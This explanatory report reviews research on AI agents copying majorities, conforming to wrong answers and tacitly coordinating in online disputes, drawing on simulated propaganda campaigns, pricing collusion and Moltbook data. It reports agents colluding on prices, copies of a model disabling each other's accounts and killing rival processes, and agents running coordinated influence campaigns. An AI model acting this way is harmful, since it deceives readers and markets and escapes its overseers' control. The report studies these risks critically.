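The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the group. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either side. At β = 3.75, a value that closely predicted GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, the next agent has an 82 per cent chance of joining the majority when the group is split 60–40.

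On the wiki, the same split would have given only 57 to 59 per cent, depending on the kind of wording and assuming equal floors. Near an even split, β is the slope of the curve. A small lead tends to grow until nearly everyone agrees if β is above 1, and fades if β is below 1. All the wording slopes on the wiki were below 1, so a thread where agents copied positions the way the wiki agents copied words would stay mixed. If they followed majorities as GPT-4 Turbo did, the thread would end up close to unanimous. Nobody seems to have measured which of these is closer to a live dispute.

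In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo described the set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expected adding goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That seems right for agents that gain by agreeing, but agents in a dispute often have a reason to prefer one side.

### When agents already lean one way

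De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless options with 100 pairs of mostly political opinions, and ran nine models in groups of 50. They needed one more term in the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias, h, is the model's own preference between the two opinions, in the same units as the lead. If h is 0.2, the agent prefers the first opinion until the second is 20 points ahead, at 60–40, where it becomes indifferent.

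The model's lean can conflict with the majority view, and which one prevails depends on the topic. In one test, 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they always converged on self-identification. When 35 started with biological sex classification, the outcome varied between runs, and when 45 did, nearly every run stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents on the same model ended up choosing renewable energy from every starting split.

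The formula predicts when a group can get stuck on the side its members would not have chosen from an even start. This requires β to be above 1 and the size of h to be below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

When the majority force β is 2, the limit is about 0.27, so agents can get stuck if a visible lead of less than 27 points would cancel their lean. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini 2.5 model, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

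The researchers also added agents that never changed their minds, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 of these agents were enough to flip a group of 50, and the group stayed flipped after they were removed. On energy, even 225 failed to produce a lasting change. If the first result held in a thread, somebody could start a campaign, withdraw the accounts and leave other people's agents to carry it on. An outside observer would then find no central direction.

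The main weakness is that the prompt gave the agents only other agents' names and opinions before asking for a choice. It included no arguments, no background and no reminder of what the agent itself had said before. With so little information, an agent may reasonably rely on how many others hold each opinion. In a public thread, it also has the arguments, its persona and its notes.

### How far current models will move

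Newer models still follow other participants, though mostly towards answers they might have given on their own. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. To measure how often each model chose each word on its own, they had it fill each blank 100 times. Then they offered it a choice between words and told it that one, two, five or ten other participants had picked the one it had chosen less often.

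When the model had sometimes written that word unprompted, one other participant raised its share by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. Ten participants had little more effect than five. When the model had never written the word but it was close in meaning to the favorite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. When the word meant something quite different, they barely changed its share. The effect varied a lot between models. With ten participants, the share of plausible words rose by 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

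The pattern suggests which disputes are most open to copying, although filling in a blank is different from taking a stance. If a model would defend a rejected contributor in some runs and the maintainers in others, the first few comments could decide which side a new agent takes. But ten comments endorsing a personal attack might have no effect on a model that would almost never endorse one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that a series of small, plausible steps can still lead a model to a position far from where it started. A long thread could do that without anybody planning it.

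### When the majority is wrong

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after actors had unanimously chosen a wrong line. People often gave the same wrong answer. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, ran a version of this experiment with models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families that can read images. The models matched lines, compared colors and judged numbers of dots. They answered correctly on their own, but when the prompt listed up to ten participants who had all given the same wrong answer, some models gave it nearly every time. For Qwen2.5 32B, the model the researchers studied most closely, harder images produced more conformity, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

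Conformity weakened when the others disagreed among themselves. It dropped markedly even when only 20 per cent of the listed answers were correct, and almost disappeared when half were. Similarly, in Asch's experiments with people, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

Calling the other participants scientists or judges also increased conformity, and calling them children or chatbots reduced it. An agent that can tell it is reading other agents may therefore copy them less than it would copy people, but most public accounts aren't labeled as agents.

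*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a public thread. Groups of 20 agents discussed a contested rule, such as a full-time return to the office. In each group, 16 agents were told to oppose the rule privately and four to support it. They took turns commenting, and each could read all earlier comments. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 per cent of the private opponents appeared neutral or supportive in public.

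The prompts encouraged this, since they told the opponents that they wanted to fit in and gave them reason to think they were outnumbered. But when YS removed both, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. The scoring is a bigger worry, because a program classified comments by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming, so an agent that was merely polite could be scored as conforming. In YS's comparison, the program agreed with human judgments 82 per cent of the time and generally found less conformity than people did.

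YS then had one voice object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same. Open opposition rose by more than 30 points in 48 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26 per cent for each of the other seven models. This seems to conflict with the image tests, where a little disagreement had a large effect. A likely reason is that the image tests had a right answer and the dissenters were pointing to it. In YS's discussions, the objector arrived late, after many supportive comments, and gave no specific argument.

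*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, also found that agents assigned a neutral position took up stances and conformed significantly to the group over the course of a debate, based on more than 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics. Still, all of these agents worked from prompts that researchers wrote. An OpenClaw agent's starting persona includes an instruction to have opinions, which might make it less likely to change its position. Agents on Moltbook barely seem to adapt to each other, which is a reason not to assume that the laboratory numbers hold on live sites.

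### Copying without checking

Copying is often sensible because it saves effort to start from something good that another participant has already found. But it matters to readers whether an agent checked an argument before repeating it.

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had 16 agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model play a search game that people had played in an earlier study. Each player picks points on a grid to find the highest hidden score, and sees the past picks and scores of three neighbors. The agents picked a point at or very near a neighbor's previous pick 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people. When the researchers told the agents to start from random points, the agents' rate rose to 86 per cent.

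Frequent copying can work well. Two mathematical search programs with the same information as the agents copied about 75 per cent of the time and scored higher. Among the programs, copying was closely tied to earning more, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation was 0.69 for people and only 0.25 for the agents, which suggests that the agents often moved to a neighbor's position whether or not the neighbor was doing well.

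In the game, the agents chose the exact center of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves unless told otherwise. Because they had all looked in the same place, they had little to learn from each other after that. Similarly, four agents that open a dispute with the same complaint can become more insistent by copying each other, but they won't learn much that is new.

### Larger groups

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about what happens as a group grows. In the majority-following experiments, larger groups had more trouble agreeing. The majority force generally weakened as the list of other agents got longer, and beyond a critical size the group could no longer settle on one option in any reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was above 1,000, the largest group they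 tried.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the outcome became more certain as the group grew. Their agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each remembered its last five meetings. The study covered 11 pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. To study large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

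When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance that the group settled on "African" rose from 0.599 with three agents to 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with a hundred and 1.00 with a thousand. In small groups, luck in the first few meetings often decided the result. In large groups the luck averaged out, and a slight bias in how the model reacts to its history decided the result.

That tilt could differ from the preference individual agents started with. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed an existing preference, and sometimes produced one where individual agents had none. Llama agents, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A platform that tests one agent alone could therefore misjudge how a group of them will behave.

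The two findings are compatible because the agents in each study saw different things. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent the whole group, so a bigger group meant a longer list. Flint and colleagues showed each agent one partner at a time, whatever the group's size, and rewarded it for matching. A public thread is more like the first design, except that hardly any agent reads a thousand comments. Agents read the part of the thread that the platform shows them.

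### How ranking feeds copying back

Every edit on the wiki moved its page back to the top of the feed, where the next agents were more likely to see it and edit it again. De Marzo and colleagues built a simple model of this, in which an agent starts a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a line at random from the last 100 in the feed and edits that page. In the model, 2.8 per cent of pages attracted 20 or more handles, compared with 3.1 per cent on the real wiki. The model's agents have no built-in preference for popular or useful pages, so visibility was enough to bring many of them to the same page.

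Forums that move a thread to the top when somebody replies work in much the same way. A quarrel between two agents keeps their thread visible, so it attracts more agents. A post made when nobody else is posting stays at the top until the next group arrives.

Sorting by votes creates a feedback loop that lasts longer than the one created by sorting by recency. An agent reads the highest-ranked comments, adopts their position and votes for them, which keeps them at the top for the next agent. Under recency sorting, a side has to keep posting to stay visible. Votes can remain after the voters have left, so a few early votes may shape what agents read for much longer. Early votes also sway human readers, who can then reinforce the loop.

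Ranking can also make a minority look like a majority. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents respond to the opinions they observe, which may differ from those the group holds. Suppose 40 of 100 comments favor merging the code, but seven of the ten top-ranked comments do. An agent with β = 2 and no prior lean has a 31 per cent chance of supporting the merge if it reads every comment and an 83 per cent chance if it reads only the top ten. Accounts that post more also make their opinions look more common than they are. An agent that runs every half hour can fill much of a thread while the people in it are asleep.

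None of the opinion experiments used a feed ranked by votes. The recency loop has operated on a real site, and the vote loop is an inference from that and from results showing that agents follow the majority.

### Who can see whom

Agents can only copy what they can see, so hiding some agents' actions from others should change how a group behaves. Ilami and Heydari tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (November 2026), using ten agents that ran on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. The agents played 1,080 games of six kinds, each lasting 20 rounds. They could not send messages, but a link let one agent see another's past moves. The researchers varied the number of links, their arrangement and, in a side analysis, their timing.

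In every game, what an agent saw others do helped predict its next move. Usually it imitated them, but in a game about going to a bar that is only pleasant when it isn't crowded, it tended to do the opposite.

Whether this helped depended on the game. More links raised the total score or left it unchanged when the moves that attracted individual agents also suited the group, but tended to lower it when agents could profit at the group's expense. In a game where each agent could pay into a shared pot or keep its money, the group did best with no links. Agents that could see each other mostly copied low contributions.

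The arrangement of links also affected scores. In the games with conflicting interests, the worst layout of 40 links was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Groups with this layout scored 13 to 33 per cent lower than groups with the best layout of 40 links. Ilami and Heydari think bad habits became established inside each cluster because too little reached it from outside, though they can't rule out other explanations.

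A public thread is close to the fully linked case, since every agent can see every comment. Going along with the visible comments is easy for each agent, but people reading the thread would be better off with independent judgments. A dispute therefore seems closer to the shared pot than to the games where everyone gains from agreeing, so showing agents less of what others have said might make their comments more informative. This is a large extrapolation from one small model playing games for points. The clusters may be the more practical warning, because agents that read only Rathbun's blog and agents that read only the maintainers' thread could each become surer of their own side while rarely seeing the other side's arguments.

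## How agents support each other without exchanging a plan

Tacit coordination starts when an agent works out that another account wants the same thing and acts to help. Copying a phrase or joining a majority isn't enough, because an agent can do either without caring who wins the dispute. Suppose an agent thinks projects should accept AI contributors, and it reads on Rathbun's blog about the plan to build a case for "AI contributor rights". It opens the matplotlib thread, sees that nobody has answered Hoffmann's point about reviewers' scarce time, and answers it. The agent has then helped Rathbun without being asked and without the two exchanging a message.

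Supporting another agent without exchanging a plan requires more of an agent than copying does. The agent has to recognise an ally and guess which move would help, given what others have done or are about to do. Researchers have studied both abilities, mostly in games with points or prices.

### Matching choices without talking

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people match each other's choices when they can't communicate. They look for a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to choose it. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random picks would match once in a hundred tries, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

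Language models are very good at matching each other's answers without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 models tasks such as naming a letter or a city. They rewarded some for any valid answer, some for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some for giving a different one. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. Copies also agreed more than people did when matching was not rewarded, but they agreed even more when it was, so they were adjusting to the goal as well as giving their usual answers.

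When the researchers told a model that it faced an identical copy, it wrote more about its partner in its reasoning, but the results hardly changed. Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies, but more often than pairs of people.

The models were worse at giving different answers. When they were rewarded for differing, copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Supporters of one side in a dispute have to settle on a position and then divide up the arguments for it. On these figures, agents that arrive together would easily find the obvious complaint and then all make it. Agents that arrive later can read what the others have covered, which makes dividing the work easier than it was in the experiment, where nobody saw their partner's answer.

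Different things may stand out to models and to people. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models in their main analysis did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle while people used a wider range of cues. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help, but when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, they did as well as people or better. So agents might converge on a detail of a dispute that human readers would have overlooked.

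### A simulated campaign

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on mutual support, reported in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. In each of 50 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from others, and could post, comment, re-share, follow or stay silent.

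The researchers ran this ten times in each of three settings. In the common-goal setting, campaigners knew the aim but not who else was pursuing it. In the known-teammates setting, they also had a list of the other campaigners. In the collective-decisions setting, they had the list and met in private every five rounds to review how their posts had done. Each campaigner proposed three ideas, and a separate agent ranked the five most popular and sent them back to the group.

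| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to other campaigners | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | n/a |
| Similarity of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Positive tone of comments within the group | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.65 |

Co-retweet similarity measures how much two agents' choices of posts to re-share overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices). An earlier version of the study, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), had only three runs per setting and very similar results. For example, re-shares within the group were 0.82, 0.96 and 0.94, and co-retweet similarity was 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35.

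Campaigners who knew nothing about each other (first column) wrote posts that were 0.23 more alike than those of ordinary agents. Giving them a list of teammates (second column) added 0.01, and letting them meet privately added another 0.04. Orlando and colleagues emphasize the second column, arguing that telling agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as letting them plan together, but the first column is more surprising. All 50 agents ran on the same model, so the model alone can't explain the 0.23 gap. Most of it must come from the campaigners' shared instructions, partly because they were all writing about one candidate, while the ordinary agents came from two opposing camps.

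Even without any list, campaigners also favoured their own side when re-sharing, choosing other campaigners 83 per cent of the time. Picking accounts at random would have produced a rate of about 18 per cent, because only nine of the 49 other accounts were campaigners.

The agents probably found each other through the hashtag. At first only campaigners knew it, so a post with it almost certainly came from an ally. But an agent instructed to spread the hashtag would re-share such a post even if it didn't recognize the author as an ally. Neither the numbers nor a reading of the feed can show whether an agent was helping an ally or re-sharing whatever suited its goal.

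Giving the campaigners a list of their teammates changed whom they supported more than what they wrote. Re-shares that went outside the group fell from 17 per cent to 4 per cent, and comments between campaigners became noticeably warmer. One agent explained, "I want to retweet this because it has already gained engagement from several teammates." An agent that does this is both copying its teammates and supporting them, because it promotes what they have already made popular.

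The effect on ordinary agents was modest. They re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times in the common-goal setting, 1.02 times with known teammates and 1.19 times with collective decisions, and comments stayed at about one for every three posts. These figures are the same in both versions of the study, so they may still be based on the original three runs.

### What the campaign leaves open

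The instructions in that setting listed each agent's teammates, but also stated that the agent "must actively coordinate" with those accounts and that "Coordination is not optional". An agent that re-shares its teammates' posts after reading this is following instructions, so the claim that simply revealing teammates is enough goes too far. Testing the effect of awareness alone would require giving the agents only the names.

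The campaigners were not independent either. One designer gave all ten the same goal, and the prompt described each as a state-sponsored operator in an orchestrated influence campaign. The designer directed the campaign centrally but left the daily decisions to the agents. In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, an article from the university where several of the researchers work, Ballon (2026) imagines such a campaign running "without a single human being in the loop". Ballon also explains that a government or political operative would first set the goal and designate the team. Independent operators never set a goal or designate a team together.

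Because there were only ten runs per setting, the researchers didn't run significance tests on the re-share network. They did test the similarity measures, but they compared all pairs of agents or posts, and pairs from the same run are hardly independent. A single larger run, with 500 agents including 100 campaigners, gave the same general picture. Co-retweet similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.32 and 0.40. Post similarity went from 0.86 to 0.91 and 0.90, so knowing the teammates mattered more than in the smaller runs, but the increase was still far below the 0.23 gap between campaigners and ordinary agents in those smaller runs. Smaller models often failed to produce sensible campaign posts.

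The common-goal setting is the closest match to agents with separate operators, because nobody gave its agents a list. Its results suggest that agents that happen to share an aim could boost each other heavily once something visible marks the posts that serve it. Real operators would word their aims differently and mix them with other tasks, so the effect should be weaker than in the simulation. How much weaker is unknown until someone runs the experiment with goals written by different people.

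### Prices without a back-channel

Pricing experiments avoid one of these problems because each agent works for its own profit rather than for a common cause. Most use some version of Bertrand competition, in which several sellers offer the same or similar products and customers favor the cheaper ones. If the products are identical and all the sellers have the same costs, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to cost.

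Computer programs can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs can learn to do this when they meet repeatedly, using Q-learning, a method of finding the most rewarding actions by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on language models reached such prices quickly and on their own. Innocuous-looking phrases in their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

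A textbook calculation shows why that concern can be enough. Suppose n sellers charge a high price and share a total profit of 1 per round, so each earns 1/n. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly the whole 1, once. The others see this and drop their prices to cost, and from then on nobody earns anything. Let δ be the value a seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's, so that 0.9 means it counts for nine tenths as much. Keeping to the high price is worth

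(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ))

and it beats undercutting if this is at least 1, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ has to be at least 0.67 with three sellers, 0.875 with eight, and 0.95 with twenty. No seller needs to promise anything, but each must see what the others charge and expect to compete with them again.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. Given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

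Anthropic calls this second result collusion too. Identical prices alone don't prove it, because fierce competition between sellers with equal costs would also produce them, though at a lower level. Anthropic reports that the prices matched but not how high they were. Fish and colleagues' results make collusion the more likely explanation, because their agents reached prices above the competitive level. Whether it would legally count as an agreement is a separate question.

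A public dispute has both of the conditions that keep prices up. Agents can see every comment and, on many sites, every vote total. They also come back, and can use their notes to keep track of who took which side. Over several threads, an agent could learn that an account it has supported tends to support it in return.

The comparison is weaker on what the agents stand to gain. A pricing agent learns its profit after every round and can tell whether holding the price was worth it. An agent in a dispute has no such figure, so it might judge success by votes, replies, or whether the maintainers gave way, and two agents on the same side might use different measures. Anyone can also join a thread at any time, while the pricing games had a fixed set of sellers. The condition on δ gets harder to meet with each added seller, and the threat of later retaliation, such as a price war, can't deter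 an account that posts once and disappears.

However, agents that want the same outcome in a dispute hardly need a threat. A seller gains by undercutting the others, so high prices last only if something deters it. An agent that wants the code merged has nothing to gain by withdrawing its support from others who want the same, and a supportive vote takes almost no effort. In that respect, cooperation is easier in a thread than in a market, and closer to Schelling's matching games. The pricing experiments mainly show that agents can read each other's public moves and respond in ways that serve the group.

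Agents don't always manage to support each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

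### What could mark an ally

Agents in a public thread have no list of teammates, but they could use details of each other's accounts to identify likely ones. A name can refer to crabs or lobsters, as Rathbun's did. A profile can include a lobster emoji or a line from the agent's persona, such as a belief that code should speak for itself. Rathbun's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Like a focal point, a sign works if enough agents interpret it the same way, even if it is unreliable. A person or a hostile agent can just as easily put a lobster in a profile.

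Agents group themselves around such signs in the laboratory. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into games that the whole group won or lost together. The agents had to elect a leader in one game and agree on whom to remove in another. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that adopted each other's votes, and scored how well the clusters matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

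The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 when the agents couldn't see which family the others belonged to. When they could, the scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 in the election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game. The researchers then gave the agents false labels, and the clusters followed the labels more closely than the real families. The agents also clustered by meaningless color labels such as teal and coral. Groups with labels needed about 30 per cent more rounds on average to decide, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent.

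These agents followed a tag and showed little sign of recognising models from their own family without one. Each model found text from its own family more predictable, but only very slightly, and the difference stayed the same whatever the label said. The games may also exaggerate the tag's effect, because the candidates for leader were interchangeable and agents had little else on which to base a choice. They may have followed the tag more as a focal point than out of loyalty. However, similar clusters appeared when the groups had to answer difficult science questions, where agents had better reasons to follow one peer over another.

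A group label alone has much less effect when helping others means giving something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided agents into groups with arbitrary names, usually eight agents in two groups, and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made a single test decision about ten points. When the agent had to split them between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none, the label alone often led it to give its own group 6 to 9 points more. Among models that had shown a large gap, the typical gap fell from about 6 points to about 2 when the agent could keep points for itself.

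Past behavior mattered more. With points at stake, watching ten rounds of play increased agents' favoritism by 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the agents also favored strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the history with ones she wrote herself. Favoritism nearly vanished when the agents saw their group treat everyone equally, and when they saw it favor the other side, they did too. This happened on all 15 models. The apparent loyalty was mostly agents copying what they had seen their group do. An agent that reads a thread where agents defend each other might therefore join in, but it might judge them on the merits if it sees other agents doing that.

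It's hard to say which version of Chen's test is closer to a thread. An agent gives up nothing by upvoting, as in the version where labels had a large effect. But three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly in both versions, with or without a history of real play. Astra did respond strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history in which the groups were polarized, so it would be wrong to call these models immune, though they may need a stronger push.

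### Do models side with other AIs?

If agents declare themselves as agents, a thread could in theory divide into machines and people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this division by placing 64 agents in two arbitrary groups and having them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients. The agents favored their own group when both groups were agents, but not when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly that applies only when the other party is identified as human. If so, it would not reliably protect people on a site where most accounts carry no label.

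Telling a model that its partner is another copy of itself doesn't reliably make it more generous. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a 20-round game in pairs. Each round, a player received ten points and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the two divided it equally. Some models were told they were playing "another AI agent", and others were told, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, they contributed less if they were told they were playing themselves, about 2.3 points less for GPT-4o. But when Claude Sonnet 4 had selfish instructions and its partner had cooperative ones, it contributed nearly four points more if it was told it was playing itself. With reworded instructions, most of the differences shrank to under one point.

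Models can also favor machine-written text without knowing who wrote it. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products or between academic papers, based on descriptions written by a person or a model. They picked the item with the machine-written description more often than human assistants did. Both models are long out of date, but if newer ones have the same preference, this shared preference could lead agents to upvote each other's comments for their style, without recognizing each other as allies.

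Copies of the same model can easily turn against each other when their goals conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. Some copies later worked out that the others just had different instructions, apologised and made peace. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

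A statement of aims is therefore likely to attract more support than a lobster emoji or the words "AI agent". Rathbun showed all three kinds of sign through its crab-scientist name, its declared identity and its campaign for contributor rights. Ember, which ran on the same OpenClaw software, still called Rathbun's behaviour indefensible. That is only one comment, but it fits Chen's finding about reputation. When an individual's record conflicted with its group label, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models she tested relied on the record, and the four smallest relied on the label.

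## What studies of Moltbook found

Most of the evidence on agents supporting each other comes from experiments in which researchers wrote every agent's instructions. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026, is closer to real deployment. Much as on Reddit, agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Within three weeks the site held more than 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That makes it the largest public record of agents replying to each other.

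In the 100 largest submolts, the number of active agents peaked at 12,029 on 31 January and the number of posts peaked at 44,566 on 7 February, after which posting fell sharply. Meta has since agreed to acquire the site, according to an *AI Magazine* article that Dube and colleagues cite. The studies below all use data from Moltbook's first month, so they describe a new site during a short initial rush.

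Outsiders can study which agents comment on each other's posts, but not which agents vote for each other. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let There Be Claws* that the public interface shows how many votes a post received but not who cast them. The totals also look unreliable. One post in their data had 886,840 upvotes. If each came from a different agent, more than half of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed in early February would have had to upvote it.

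### Bursts of comments

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for posts that several agents acted on at almost the same time. They collected 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments by 11,874 agents over 30 days. They defined an episode as at least five different agents acting on the same target within ten minutes, and they merged overlapping ten-minute windows into one episode. For example, five agents that comment on the same post between 12:00 and 12:09 form an episode, and a sixth that comments at 12:11 may extend it.

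Researchers found 5,479 episodes on posts, which involved 8.8 agents on average and lasted about four minutes. The definition of an episode allows votes as well as comments, but these were probably bursts of comments, because practically all the agent activity in the data consists of posts and comments rather than individual votes.

The researchers then compared posts that had an episode with posts from the same submolt and about the same time that had none. They reported the difference as a lift:

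lift = 100 × (average with episode − average without) / average without

Posts with an episode had 506 per cent more engagement in their first five days. They also appeared 243 per cent more often in snapshots of the site's feeds, though there were only 31 snapshots, covering at most 3,100 posts in total.

Five quick comments are associated with a post becoming popular, but they may not be the cause. A post that interests agents will attract comments in the first ten minutes and more over the next five days, even if the early ones have no effect on the later ones. Matching posts by submolt, time and author activity doesn't make them equally interesting.

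The burst can also inflate the lift directly, because the five-day count starts when the post appears and Mukherjee and colleagues describe no step that removes the episode's own comments. Posts in their data averaged about 1.8 comments. If a matched post gets 1.8 comments and a post with an episode gets only the 8.8 in the burst, the lift is already nearly 400 per cent, even though nobody else has reacted. Much of the 506 per cent lift could therefore be the burst's own comments, though this calculation is rough because engagement includes votes and the matched posts may have a different average.

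Bursts of comments can also happen without an organiser. Dube and colleagues counted 814,983 comments on 5 February, or about 5,700 every ten minutes. When agents that wake on timers and read the same feed post that many comments, five of them will often comment on the same post by chance.

Some of the activity came from accounts connected with the site itself. Mukherjee and colleagues traced 2,328 agents, about a fifth of the total, to Schlicht's X handle, and explain that he created many agents for maintenance and testing. When they excluded system-linked activity, the number of matched posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, the engagement lift fell to 365 per cent, and the exposure lift fell to 105 per cent.

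That explanation for the 2,328 agents may be incomplete. The ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion all carry Schlicht's handle, which would be surprising if they were only test accounts. The site might also have filled in his handle for agents with no confirmed owner, in which case the researchers removed some ordinary agents along with the founder's.

The lift ranged from 352 to 506 per cent across six combinations of group size and time window, so it doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. The default setting gave the highest figure. But the smaller set of results for bursts on comments contains an error somewhere, because it lists 13 episodes with an average of 4.15 agents, and the default definition requires at least five.

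Mukherjee and colleagues also want other researchers to use the data to train detectors of coordinated agents. Nobody has a verified list of such agents, so they made substitute labels from Moltbook's spam flags. A post gets a positive label if the site marked it as spam and a burst of agents acted on it. An agent gets a positive label if it repeatedly takes part in such bursts.

These labels are weak, as the researchers stress. An agent that politely answers every new post will answer a lot of spam, and can get the same label as an agent promoting it. A campaign that moderators miss gets no label. A detector that matches the labels perfectly would therefore predict what Moltbook flags, which could be quite different from what agents coordinate.

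### Can timing show who is in control?

Even if a burst is real, the agents in it may not have acted on their own. Journalists at 404 Media found that a flaw in Moltbook's database let people post as any agent. Even without that flaw, an operator can tell an agent what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour by looking at when agents post.

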